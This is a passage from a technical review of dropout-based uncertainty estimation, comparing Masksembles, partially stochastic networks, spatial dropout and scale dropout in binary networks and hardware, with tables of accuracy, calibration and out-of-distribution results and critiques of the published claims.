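|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 71% | 0.07 | 50 hours |
| MC dropout | random | 69% | 0.03 | 80 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.7 | 72% | 0.03 | 55 hours |
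| Masksembles | 0.3 | 71% | 0.02 | 60 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.2 | 70% | 0.02 | 70 hours |
| Deep ensemble | – | 74% | 0.02 | 200 hours |

Less overlap improved calibration at first but left each thinned network with fewer units, which reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Masksembles matched the ensemble's 92% accuracy, compared with 90% for MC dropout. But its network was 2.3 times the size of MC dropout's, so some of the gain may come from the extra units. Using four passes also put MC dropout at a disadvantage, since its average usually improves with more passes. The ImageNet result, which compared networks of equal size, is therefore stronger evidence that a few well-chosen masks can replace a large supply of random ones.

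### How much randomness does a network need?

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) proves that n random numbers can be enough for a Bayesian network whose output has n dimensions, so not every weight has to be random. In one of the paper's constructions, n extra units in a hidden layer have normally distributed biases, and every other weight is fixed.

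The proof relies on writing any random output as a fixed function of the input and independent noise, y = f(η, x). For example, a normally distributed output is y = μ(x) + σ(x)η. If f is continuous, a wide enough network can approximate it as closely as desired. The noise has to enter before the last layer, and each hidden layer needs enough non-random units to pass on the full input.

The theorem does not justify using one random bit per layer. It requires continuous noise, which can take infinitely many values, while L bits produce at most 2^L outputs for a given input. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. It offers even less support in classification, where a network without randomness can already output the correct class probabilities. The theorem concerns matching the label distribution and does not establish that the spread across passes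 measures epistemic uncertainty.

The experiments are more informative. Sharma and colleagues trained a large residual network with a separate normal distribution for each random weight and averaged five passes:

| Random part of the network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
| All layers | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
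| First layer | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
| Last block and output layer | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

Making everything random was worse than using no randomness, and randomness near the output gave the best NLL. Making all the weights random showed no systematic benefit across four inference methods and eight data sets. In small regression networks, performance on ordinary test data improved with the first random weights and then levelled off. On test data from a gap in the training range, adding still more random weights made performance worse.

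Full randomness also does not guarantee finding the posterior. Sharma and colleagues examined three long sampling runs that other researchers had produced with 512 specialized processors. The runs gave the same label to 90% of CIFAR-10 test images but to fewer than 60% under some kinds of distortion, so they had not fully explored the posterior.

None of these experiments used dropout or shared bits. They support placing randomness in a few layers, but where those layers have many random weights, each weight still varies independently.

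### Separate normalization layers instead of random bits

*Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024) removes randomness from prediction. Its network has one set of convolution weights but M versions of every normalization layer. A counter in each layer selects version 1 for the first pass, version 2 for the second, and so on. Because the counters advance together, there are M possible networks, not M^L.

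One way to build the ensemble is to train a complete network, freeze its weights and train new normalization layers for each member. Hardware that processes several inputs at once can run all M members in one pass. This pass still takes M times as much arithmetic as a single network because the method copies the input M times, although the paper describes it as needing no additional computation. Hardware that cannot process batches runs M passes in sequence.

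The paper reports that parameters other than the convolution weights and biases make up about 1% of the total, so copying the normalization layers takes little memory. The copies take a larger share of memory in a binary network. The example layer has 1.18 million weights, and each of its 512 output channels needs four normalization numbers (γ, β, and the stored mean and variance). Storing four additional versions of these numbers at 32 bits adds about 0.7% to the layer's memory if the weights are also 32-bit, but about 21% if the weights are one-bit.

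Accuracy stayed close to that of a single network. With five members, VGG-19 remained at 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 73.9% to 74.2% on CIFAR-100, while RepVGG-A1 fell from 76.4% to 75.8% on CIFAR-100. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, five fully separate networks gained 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on CIFAR-100. The comparison is indirect, but it suggests that members with the same convolution weights make similar mistakes.

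The regression results show more clearly that two methods can predict equally well on average while one estimates its own error much less accurately. Tiny Deep Ensemble had the lowest or joint lowest RMSE on six of ten data sets (the paper counts eight), but its NLL was worse than that of MC dropout on most of them. On Boston housing, both methods had an RMSE of 2.97, but the NLL was 4.92 for Tiny Deep Ensemble and 2.46 for MC dropout. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the worse NLL to training for low RMSE instead of low NLL.

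## Spatial dropout: one random bit for each feature map

Spatial dropout began as a training method for a network that locates elbows, wrists and other joints in photographs. Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, found that ordinary dropout lengthened training without preventing overfitting. They instead gave each feature map a single random bit, which kept or dropped the whole map. This improved the results, especially on FLIC, a set of film stills with only 3,987 training images. They switched dropout off after training, as usual, and later work kept the random bits on at test time.

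### Why dropping single pixels removes little

Tompson and colleagues placed the dropout layer before a 1 × 1 convolution, which combines one value from every map at each position and uses no neighbouring values. So although the network learns differently under ordinary and spatial dropout, at any single position both methods drop each map's value with probability p, independently of the other maps.

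A feature map uses the same weights at every position, so training adjusts each weight by the sum of the corrections from all positions. Neighbouring positions usually have similar values and produce similar corrections. If ordinary dropout zeroes one position, its neighbours still move the weight in almost the same direction. Tompson and colleagues conclude that ordinary dropout then acts like a lower learning rate and does not make the maps more independent.

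For an 8 × 8 map with p = 0.15, ordinary dropout keeps 85% of the 64 values on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, so the map contributes at nearly constant strength in every training pass. Spatial dropout keeps the whole map in 85% of passes and drops it entirely in the other 15%, when the network has to produce the right output from the remaining maps.

### Which values and weights share a bit

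Let Z(c, i, j) be the value of map c at row i and column j. Ordinary dropout replaces it by

m(c, i, j) · Z(c, i, j) / (1 − p),

and spatial dropout by

m(c) · Z(c, i, j) / (1 − p), with m(c) equal to 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.

Spatial dropout draws one bit m(c) for each feature map c and applies it at every position. For C maps of H × W values, this reduces the number of bits per pass from C·H·W to C.

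In the example layer, which has 3 × 3 kernels, 256 input maps, 512 output maps and 64 positions, one bit controls all 64 values of an input map. Dropping input map c is equivalent to setting W(k, c, τ) to zero for every output map k and every position τ in the window, which is 512 × 9 = 4,608 weights.

This makes spatial dropout a closer match to the Bayesian derivation than element-wise dropout is. The derivation draws one set of weights and uses it for the whole input, and spatial dropout likewise applies one set of kernels at every position in a pass. Element-wise dropout can drop the input to a given kernel weight at one position and keep it at the next, so the effective kernel changes as the window moves. The match shows only that passes with spatial dropout are draws from a distribution over ordinary convolutional networks, not that this distribution is closer to the true posterior.

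### MC-SpatialDropout in binary networks

Ahmed and colleagues applied the idea to binary networks under the name MC-SpatialDropout. Zhang and colleagues had already used one random bit per map at test time in 2019, and *High-Performance FPGA-based Accelerator for Bayesian Neural Networks* had implemented the same masks in hardware in 2021. MC-SpatialDropout added the one-bit weights and the magnetic circuit.

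During training, a binary network keeps a real-valued weight behind each binary one. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network normalizes the real-valued weights of a layer, W̄ = (W − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are their mean and standard deviation.
2. It takes the signs of the results as the binary weights.
3. It draws one random bit for each feature map and computes the output.
4. The training algorithm uses the error to adjust the real-valued weights.

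Subtracting the mean balances the signs. Without this step, the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 would become three +1s and one −1. Subtracting their mean of 0.2 gives 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, which become two +1s and two −1s.

The objective to minimize is

task loss + λ Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²,

where Wₗ contains the real-valued weights of layer l and λ lies between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. A penalty on the binary weights would have no effect, because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1. Ahmed and colleagues had used a special penalty for binary networks in their earlier SpinDrop designs and returned here to ordinary weight decay.

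They describe the method as mathematically equivalent to MC dropout. The objective has the same form, but its justification does not carry over completely. Gal and Ghahramani derive weight decay from a normal prior on the weights that the network computes with. If those weights are all +1 or −1 and p is fixed, the term from the prior is constant and the derivation gives no weight decay. The normalization also cancels the scale of the real-valued weights, so halving all of them leaves every binary weight unchanged. Weight decay here is better understood as an aid to training than as a statement about prior beliefs.

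### Two layouts on the memory array

Hardware designers commonly store a convolutional layer in one of two ways, and Ahmed and colleagues designed their circuit for both.

In the column layout, each kernel fills one column of an array with 2,304 rows. Each input map feeds nine of these rows, one for each position in the window. A single random-bit generator controls all nine. A logic gate combines its bit with the signal that normally activates the rows, so they stay inactive when the map is dropped.

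The split layout uses nine smaller arrays, one for each position in the window, each with 256 rows and 512 columns. Input map 17, for example, feeds row 17 of all nine arrays, so its generator connects to that row in every array. Both layouts need one generator per input map, or 256. The dropout circuit stays off while the chip is storing weights.

The array processes one window position at a time, so a dropped map must stay dropped for all 64 steps to avoid SpinDrop's inconsistent masks. The circuit reads the magnetic junction only at the first step, and a latch holds the result for the rest of the pass. A control signal blocks further readings, so the circuit can prepare the junction for its next random bit.

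### Where the ninefold saving comes from

SpinDrop has one generator for each row, and spatial dropout has one for each group of nine rows. The ratio is K², the number of positions in the window, so it would be 25 for 5 × 5 kernels and 1 for 1 × 1 kernels. The generators' area and power fall by the same factor.

Spatial dropout reduces the number of random bits further, by a factor of 9 × 64 = 576, because SpinDrop also redraws its bits at every window position. With 1 × 1 kernels, spatial dropout would need as many generators as SpinDrop but only 1/64 as many random bits.

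The saving can disappear when dropout acts on the extracted features, the maps that the last convolutional layer passes to the classifier. If the network first averages each map to a single number, as the usual versions of ResNet do, spatial dropout becomes ordinary dropout because both use one bit per number.

Without the averaging, all H × W values of a map enter the classifier together and share one bit. Ahmed and colleagues list a ninefold saving for this case too, but they describe the shared group as having H × W rows, so the saving is ninefold only if the final maps are 3 × 3. For 4 × 4 maps it would be 16-fold. The circuit does not have to hold the bits, because the classifier receives all its inputs in one step.

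### Where to place the dropout layers

Ahmed and colleagues trained binary versions of VGG, ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.15. Accuracy differed by only about 0.2 percentage points whether they applied dropout to the extracted features or before the later convolutional layers. Dropout before every convolutional layer was far more harmful, reducing VGG's accuracy from about 90% to 75%.

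Their explanation is that early layers have fewer feature maps, so a random mask is likely to remove most of them, but the arithmetic does not support this. VGG networks usually have at least 64 maps after the first convolution, and with p = 0.15 the chance of losing more than half of 64 maps is less than one in a billion. The input image is an exception because it has only three colour channels. If the experiment also applied dropout there, 39% of passes would have lost at least one channel.

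Another explanation is that the activations are binary. If the maps' contributions to a weighted sum are independent and centred on zero, dropping 15% of the maps changes the sign of about 13% of the sums, however many maps there are. When a sum moves from slightly above zero to slightly below, the output jumps from +1 to −1 in a binary network but changes only a little in a 32-bit network. With dropout in every layer, these errors accumulate from layer to layer. Ahmed and colleagues also note that binary networks are more sensitive to the drop probability and recommend values between 10% and 20%.

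The same masks reduce accuracy less in networks with higher precision. Zhang and colleagues placed spatial dropout before every convolutional layer of a 50-layer residual network, also with p = 0.15, and measured 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 93.7% without it. Their network had 32-bit weights, but it also had residual blocks, where a dropped map affected only the correction that the block added, so the comparison does not separate the effect of precision from that of the residual blocks.

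The FPGA paper from 2021 shows a more gradual trade-off. It applied spatial dropout with p = 0.25 to an 8-bit ResNet-18 with fewer channels than usual and varied how many layers had dropout, counting from the output. The last column gives the entropy on random-noise images. This entropy cannot exceed 2.30 for ten classes.

| Layers with dropout | Passes | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | Entropy on noise |
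|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 3 | 92.8% | 4.9% | 0.36 |
| Last half | 100 | 91.1% | 2.7% | 1.27 |
| Last two thirds | 3 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 1.05 |

Dropout in more layers improved calibration and increased the network's uncertainty on noise, but lowered accuracy by up to three points. The effect on accuracy depended on the task. A VGG-11 network that recognized house numbers was more accurate with dropout in all layers and 100 passes (96.5%) than with dropout in the last layer and three passes (95.4%).

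Ahmed and colleagues found a similar benefit for out-of-distribution detection when they moved dropout in the binary ResNet-18 from the extracted features to the last two convolutional layers:

| OOD images | Detected, dropout on extracted features | Detected, dropout in last two convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 99.56% | 100% |
| Uniform noise | 99.94% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 96.1% | 100% |
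| CIFAR-10 with uniform noise | 81.68% | 92.26% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 83.02% | 99.98% |
| STL10 (photographs) | 64.39% | 97.39% |

The paper's results table lists the largest improvement, from 64.39% to 97.39%, under STL10, but the text attributes it to CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. The text is probably wrong, because the table has separate figures for CIFAR-10 with uniform noise.

If the set is STL10, a high detection rate is not clearly desirable. Nine of STL10's ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks, are also in CIFAR-10. A network can correctly recognize a cat in an STL10 photograph, yet it would score higher by refusing to answer. Ahmed and colleagues also do not report how many ordinary CIFAR-10 images each placement flags, so part of the gain could come from lower confidence on all images.

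The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of sharing random bits. If the ResNet-18 averages its final maps in the usual way, spatial dropout on the extracted features is identical to ordinary dropout. In that case, the improvement comes from adding randomness earlier in the network, before further nonlinear steps, and ordinary dropout in the same layers might have produced it too.

### Skipping the dropped maps

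Spatial dropout can also reduce the computation in each pass. In *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications*, Rock, Azevedo and colleagues (2021) remove dropped maps from the calculation, along with the parts of the kernels that would have multiplied them. This leaves a smaller convolution, which standard convolution programs can run faster. Ordinary dropout scatters zeros through every map, and those programs multiply zeros like any other number.

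With p = 0.75, a layer uses a quarter of its input maps, so it needs a quarter of the multiplications. Rock and colleagues measured a preliminary speedup of up to 3.8 times, close to the ideal 4. In principle, the preceding layer could also skip the kernels that produce the dropped maps. The binary networks use p = 0.15, where the ideal speedup from skipping unused inputs is only 1.18 times.

With high drop probabilities, the network needs more maps to stay accurate. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Rock and colleagues used a ResNet-20 with three times the usual number of maps. Most layers then have nine times as many weights and multiplications, which a fourfold reduction cannot offset.

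They achieved a more certain gain by limiting dropout to the later layers. On a Jetson Nano, a small computer for mobile devices, they tested a network that finds the outline of a human body. The earlier layers run once, and three copies of the later layers, each with its own random dropout, then process the stored result together. The results use the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. If the regions have 100 and 80 pixels and share 60, the score is 0.67.

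| Method | Time per image | Dice score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.9 s | 0.791 | 0.035 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 2.7 s | 0.889 | 0.007 |
| Spatial dropout, three full passes | 2.8 s | 0.855 | 0.013 |
| Spatial dropout, early layers run once | 1.4 s | 0.855 | 0.013 |

Running the early layers once halved the time without changing the result. The ensemble was still better on both measures, but it took almost twice as long and needed three sets of weights in memory.

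### Dropping more maps at test time than in training

The Bayesian derivation uses the same drop probability in training and prediction. Rock and colleagues used a higher one for prediction. A high probability in training teaches the network to cope with missing maps, but they argue that it also encourages the network to store the same important features in several maps. The thinned networks then give similar answers. Training with a moderate probability and predicting with a higher one should leave the maps more varied and make the passes disagree more.

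They trained networks with dropout probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7, then tested each with probabilities between 0 and 0.9 on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur. At the strongest level of distortion, calibration improved considerably when the test probability was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the training probability. As the test probability rose, accuracy soon fell in networks trained with little dropout, but fell only slightly in those trained with more.

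The best combination was 0.1 in training and 0.3 at test time. With three passes, it matched or exceeded an ensemble of three networks in accuracy and calibration, especially on strongly distorted images. The comparison favours dropout, however, because the single wide network had about three times as many weights as the whole ensemble, which consisted of ResNet-20s of normal width. Training with 0.5 and testing with 0.75 gave slightly worse results but allowed the 3.8-fold speedup.

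After scaling by 1/(1 − p), a map with value Z has a variance of Z² · p/(1 − p) across passes. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 increases p/(1 − p) from 0.11 to 0.43, which nearly doubles the standard deviation. The higher p works as an adjustable correction for overconfidence, much like temperature scaling, but it would make an underconfident network even less confident. The passes also no longer come from the distribution that training fitted, so one has to justify the chosen p by testing it.

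*Rate-In* (Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the drop probability p separately for each layer and each image, without using labels. The algorithm applies dropout to a layer and estimates the mutual information between the layer's input and output, a measure of how much can be inferred about one from the other. If dropout has destroyed more information than a set limit, the algorithm lowers p; otherwise it raises p. It repeats this until the information loss is close to the limit or it reaches a maximum number of attempts, then moves on to the next layer.

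Zeevi and colleagues report better calibration on medical images than with fixed dropout probabilities. The method is not specific to spatial dropout, and the user still has to choose the limit on lost information. The repeated estimates also add computation for every image, which works against the purpose of using spatial dropout on a small device.

### Recent uses in medical imaging

Spatial dropout was still used to estimate uncertainty in 2025 and 2026, particularly in medical segmentation. These applications run on ordinary processors, where the number of random bits matters little. *HANS-Net* (2025), a network that outlines the liver and its tumours in CT scans, applies spatial dropout to its feature maps and passes them to two small convolutional layers that produce the output. Only the outputs of these last layers differ between passes.

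*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested a similar placement on blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The network applied spatial dropout with p = 0.3 just before the final 1 × 1 convolution, and each prediction averaged 30 passes. Maganti scored the uncertainty by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a wrongly labelled pixel has a higher uncertainty than a correctly labelled one. An AUROC of 0.5 means random guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

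| Method | AUROC for errors | ECE | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.500 | 0.245 | 0.08 s |
| Spatial dropout, 30 passes | 0.722 | 0.035 | 2.65 s |
| Six rotated or mirrored copies of the image | 0.881 | 0.035 | 0.86 s |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.833 | 0.031 | 3.90 s |

Spatial dropout greatly improved calibration but was clearly the weakest of the three multi-pass methods at locating errors. The placement offers an explanation. If w_c is the final layer's weight for map c, the variance of a pixel's logit over masks is

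[p / (1 − p)] · Σ_c w_c² Z(c, i, j)².

This variance is large wherever the feature maps have large values, including the middle of a clearly visible vessel. Maganti did observe moderate uncertainty inside vessels, where the predictions were usually right, while most errors were at vessel edges and thin tips. With the same trained weights, ordinary dropout in the same place would give each pixel the same variance as spatial dropout, because a 1 × 1 convolution computes each pixel from only one value in each map. The result is therefore evidence against this placement, not against sharing bits.

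The time comparison also depends on the implementation. The 30 passes took about 33 times as long as a single pass, even though everything before the dropout layer is identical in all of them. Storing the feature maps and repeating only the final layer would take little more time than one pass, which would make spatial dropout much faster than processing six copies of the image.

In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) studied brain tumours in three-dimensional scans of 126 patients. They dropped whole three-dimensional feature maps with probability 0.2 and averaged 20 passes. One of their two networks was trained with dropout, and the other was an existing network to which they added dropout only for prediction.

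In both networks, dropout changed the Dice scores by less than 0.01. Uncertainty identified errors with an AUROC of about 0.98, but a high AUROC is easier to reach here because most of a scan is background, which a network labels correctly and with little uncertainty. For the network with added dropout, uncertainty also helped to identify patients whose tumours were harder to segment. The quarter of patients with the highest uncertainty had a median Dice score of 0.835 for the whole tumour, against 0.925 for the quarter with the lowest.

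The network trained with dropout failed on the enhancing tumour, the region that doctors use to assess treatment. Wong and colleagues report a Dice score of 0.714 and an ECE of 0.915 there, compared with 0.918 and 0.170 for the other network. The failing network's two scores are hard to reconcile, because an average calibration gap of 0.915 would mean that it was confidently wrong at nearly all the evaluated points, whereas a Dice score of 0.714 requires it to find more than half of the region.

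The entropy values are clearer evidence of overconfidence. On the enhancing tumour, entropy averaged only 0.054 and was no higher for patients whose Dice error exceeded 40% than for patients with good results. On the whole tumour, the same network was better calibrated than the other (an ECE of 0.091 against 0.232). Therefore, training with dropout, as the Bayesian derivation requires, did not ensure reliable uncertainty on the enhancing tumour, where it mattered most.

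## Scale dropout: one random bit for each layer

Scale dropout uses even fewer random bits than spatial dropout, with only one for each layer. Ahmed and colleagues designed it for binary networks, where the bit determines whether the layer uses its learned scale vector in a given pass.

### Dropping to ones instead of zeros

A bit that controls a whole layer cannot set the layer's output to zero, because nothing about the image would then reach the next layer. With five layers and p = 0.2, two thirds of passes would lose the image. Plain networks such as VGG lack the skip connections that prevent this loss in stochastic depth.

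Scale dropout replaces the scales with ones, which Ahmed and colleagues call unitary dropout. The layer uses the scale vector

α̂ = d·α + (1 − d)·1, with d equal to 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise,

where the last 1 stands for a vector of ones. Suppose three channels have weighted sums of 4, −6 and 10 and scales of 1.3, 0.8 and 1. The layer outputs 5.2, −4.8 and 10 when it keeps the scales, and 4, −6 and 10 when it drops them. The image's information survives either way.

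The equation in *Scale-Dropout* is α̂ = α·d, without the second term. Taken literally, it would set dropped scales to zero, but Ahmed and colleagues state in the text that they become one. In a diagram, they use p for the probability of keeping the scales, but in their conclusion they use it for the probability of dropping them.

A small conventional memory on the chip stores each layer's scales in one row, as 32-bit numbers. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of its inputs, applies or bypasses the scales according to the random bit.

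For a single prediction without sampling, the network keeps all its scales. Ordinary dropout uses the average multiplier, 1 − p, and the equivalent here would be (1 − p)α + p. For α = 1.3 and p = 0.5, that average is 1.15, but Ahmed and colleagues use the full 1.3. This mismatch may therefore account for part of any gain from averaging random passes.

### Other ways to drop a scale

Ahmed and colleagues describe three alternatives but report results only for the unitary version with one bit per layer.

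- Element-wise scale dropout gives each scale its own bit. The example layer would need 512 bits, one for each output channel, so most of the saving in random numbers would disappear.
- Average scale dropout replaces all the scales with their mean ᾱ. If every scale in a layer is 0.2, unitary dropout makes the layer's output five times larger when the bit is 0, while average dropout leaves it unchanged.
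- Random scale dropout replaces a dropped scale with a draw from a fixed distribution, such as a uniform one. It can produce a spread even when α = 1, but each such draw takes many random bits.

In the last version, if the replacement has mean 1 and variance v, the multiplier's variance is p(1 − p)(α − 1)² + pv. A uniform distribution between 0.5 and 1.5 has v = 0.083. With p = 0.2 and α = 1, a weighted sum of 2 would have a variance of about 0.067, compared with zero for the unitary version.

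The *NeuSpin* overview by Ahmed and colleagues also describes a method that learns a probability distribution for the scale vector while each binary weight keeps a single value. The spread of each scale is learned, so it does not depend on the distance between α and one. The hardware has to store these distributions in memory cells with several levels and draw samples from them.

### Choosing the drop probability

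Using scale dropout in every binary layer removes the need to search for the best placement. Ahmed and colleagues also avoid searching for the drop probability p by using a rule of thumb. Layers with relatively few parameters get 10% or 20%, and layers with many parameters get a larger value, such as 50%. They do not give the parameter count that separates the two groups. They used 20% throughout the medical segmentation networks.

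The rule is based on the plausible assumption that large layers tolerate disturbance better. But how much a layer's output changes when its scales become one depends on the values of those scales, so a 50% drop probability may have almost no effect in one large layer and a strong effect in another.

### A penalty on the average scale

The training objective is

task loss + λ Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖² + φ Σₗ (1 − μₗ)²,

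where Wₗ contains the real-valued weights behind the binary weights of layer l, and μₗ is the mean of the layer's scale vector. Both λ and φ are 10⁻⁵. The last term is new. Ordinary dropout sets values to zero and its weight decay pulls weights towards zero, so Ahmed and colleagues reason that a method that sets scales to one should pull them towards one. They also want positive scales, because a negative scale would reverse the sign of a channel's output.

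The penalty only partly achieves this because it depends on the mean alone. Scales of −1 and 3 incur no penalty, just like scales of 0.5 and 1.5, because both pairs have a mean of one.

The Bayesian derivation would give a different penalty. With a normal prior centred on one for each scale, the calculation that produced weight decay gives a term proportional to (1 − p) Σₖ (αₖ − 1)², which pulls every scale towards one. The average of (αₖ − 1)² over a layer's channels equals (μ − 1)² plus the variance of the scales. Ahmed and colleagues penalize only (μ − 1)², so their objective is inspired by the Bayesian one but does not follow from it.

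Leaving out the variance helps in practice, because scale dropout produces a spread only if scales differ from one, and a strong penalty on each scale would remove the spread used to help measure uncertainty. With φ = 10⁻⁵, the penalty is weak in any case. A layer whose scales average 2 adds 0.00001 to the loss, while a single image adds about 0.1 when the model gives its correct class a probability of 0.9.

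### The spread from one layer

Let s be a channel's weighted sum, including the bias. The output is αs with probability 1 − p and s with probability p. The two values differ by (α − 1)s, so the variance is

p(1 − p)(α − 1)²s².

For α = 1.3, s = 2 and p = 0.2, the layer outputs 2.6 in 80% of passes and 2 in the rest. The variance is 0.16 × 0.09 × 4 = 0.058. If the bit set the output to zero instead, the variance would be 0.16 × 2.6² = 1.08, about 19 times as large.

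The following table keeps s = 2 and p = 0.2 and changes only the scale:

| Scale α | Output when kept | Output when dropped | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.410 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.160 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.006 |
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 2 | 0.640 |

A scale near one gives almost no spread at any drop probability. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the variance by a factor of 2.8, while raising α from 1.1 to 1.3 increases it ninefold. The learned scales therefore matter more than the drop probability, which users control, but Ahmed and colleagues do not report the scales' values.

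There is also no direct reason for the scales to be far from one when the network has learned little. Training fits them to the data, and the same scales apply to every image, so an unfamiliar image changes the spread only by producing different weighted sums.

### Batch normalization can cancel the scale

Ahmed and colleagues place batch normalization directly after the scale. They do not analyse how the two interact. The argument below is a deduction from their equations, not a published finding about scale dropout.

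Suppose a channel's weighted sums over a mini-batch are 2, 4 and 6. In training, batch normalization turns them into about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying the sums by a scale of 1.3 gives 2.6, 5.2 and 7.8, but their mean and standard deviation also grow by a factor of 1.3, so the normalized values are the same. Any positive scale cancels in this way, apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε.

If the whole mini-batch shares one mask, keeping or dropping positive scales therefore makes practically no difference during training. The masks cannot reduce co-adaptation between scales and weights, which was one of the reasons for introducing them. The task loss also barely depends on the value of a positive scale. The penalty pushes all scales in a layer equally hard, so it cannot move them apart. Any differences between the scales come from their starting values and from small gradients due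 to ε, which the Adam training algorithm can amplify because it adjusts its steps to the typical size of each gradient.

If each image in the mini-batch has its own mask, the cancellation is incomplete. Some images then have scaled sums and others unscaled ones, but all share one mean and standard deviation. The masks therefore affect the loss, so training can adapt the network to them.

Ahmed and colleagues write that they sample a scaled network for each forward pass in training and use only that network for the iteration. They then average the gradients over the mini-batch. This wording suggests one mask per mini-batch, but they do not say so.

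Earlier work on binary networks supports the cancellation argument. *Bi-Real Net* (2018) uses a scale during training and removes it afterwards. This works because dividing the stored mean and standard deviation by the same scale leaves the normalized output unchanged. In *Back to Simplicity* (2019), Bethge, Yang and colleagues argue that batch normalization makes it hard to learn a useful scale. In their tests with a binary 18-layer residual network, adding scales lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on other design choices.

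Exact cancellation would have left accuracy unchanged, so it does not fully explain this result. The cancellation was probably inexact because Bethge and colleagues tested scales computed from both the weights and the inputs. The part from the inputs varies across an image, so dividing by one standard deviation per channel cannot remove it. Scale dropout uses one learned number per channel, so the cancellation argument applies to it directly.

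### Why the scale matters again at test time

The stored averages that batch normalization uses after training come from many batches, some with the scales kept and others with the scales dropped.

For the channel with weighted sums of 2, 4 and 6, a scale of 1.3 and p = 0.2, the stored mean approaches 0.8 × 5.2 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.96. The stored standard deviation is about 2.03. With these constants, the normalized values are:

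| Weighted sum | Scale kept | Scale dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.16 | −1.46 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.47 |
| 6 | 1.40 | 0.51 |

The constants match neither state exactly, so the two kinds of pass now give different results. With one mask per mini-batch, this mismatch is the only source of the spread. If the network stored separate averages for the two states, all positive scales would cancel again and every pass would give the same prediction.

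That would weaken the Bayesian interpretation considerably. The derivation assumes that training fits the same random networks that later make the predictions. Here, the choice of mask would make almost no difference during training, and the disagreement at test time would come from using blended constants. The disagreement could still help detect unusual images, but only experiments could establish that. A direct check would be to train the same network twice, once with a mask for each image and once with a mask for each mini-batch, and compare NLL and calibration.

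### A dropped scale shifts a threshold

In a binary network, the sign function follows normalization and keeps only whether the result is positive or negative. Without normalization, scale dropout would have no effect on the next layer, because multiplying by a positive scale does not change a number's sign.

*FINN* (2016), a framework for running binary networks on FPGAs, replaces batch normalization and the sign function with a comparison between the weighted sum and a fixed threshold. *A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2026) restates this equivalence, which is exact. It also gives a simple description of scale dropout. For γ > 0, the channel outputs +1 if

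s ≥ c/α when the scale is kept, and s ≥ c when it is dropped,

where c = μ − σβ/γ combines the stored mean and standard deviation with the learned γ and β. The random bit thus chooses between two thresholds for each channel, and a pass with the scale dropped differs only for sums that lie between them.

In the small example with β = 0, the thresholds are 3.82 and 4.96. A sum of 4 lies between them, so its output changes from +1 to −1 when the scale is dropped. The outputs for sums of 2 and 6 stay the same.

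The example layer adds 2,304 products of +1 or −1. If these are independent and balanced, the sum has a standard deviation of 48 and is always an even number. With no bias and α = 1.3, the effect of the random bit depends on c:

| c | Threshold, scale kept | Threshold, scale dropped | Sums that change sign | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |
| 5 | 3.85 | 5 | 4 | 1.7% |
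| 30 | 23.1 | 30 | 24, 26, 28 | 4.3% |

A threshold of zero stays at zero whatever the scale. IR-Net, the binary training method that Ahmed and colleagues extended, may keep many thresholds close to zero. *Forward and Backward Information Retention for Accurate Binary Neural Networks* (2019) introduced IR-Net, which balances the signs of the weights by subtracting their mean, as MC-SpatialDropout does. The weighted sums therefore average about zero if the inputs all have the same mean. The stored mean is then also near zero, so a channel reacts to scale dropout mainly if its learned β is not near zero.

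Residual networks are more complicated because they may add a shortcut value after normalization and before the next sign function, which makes the threshold differ from position to position. The medical segmentation networks use 4-bit activations, which have up to 15 thresholds per channel instead of one, so a dropped scale has more chances to change the output.

The threshold view also suggests a simpler circuit for binary networks without shortcuts. The chip could store two thresholds per channel and use the random bit to select one, avoiding 32-bit multiplication. *FINN* gives an idea of the saving, reporting that a threshold comparison for a 16-bit sum takes 6 lookup tables on an FPGA, whereas ordinary normalization followed by the sign function takes 40 lookup tables, 55 registers and two dedicated arithmetic blocks.

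### Gains from sampling, and the passes they take

Averaging random passes raised the accuracy of the binary ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 from 84.63% to 86.05%, or 142 more correct answers out of 10,000. Ahmed and colleagues do not say whether the 84.63% comes from one random pass or one pass with all scales kept.

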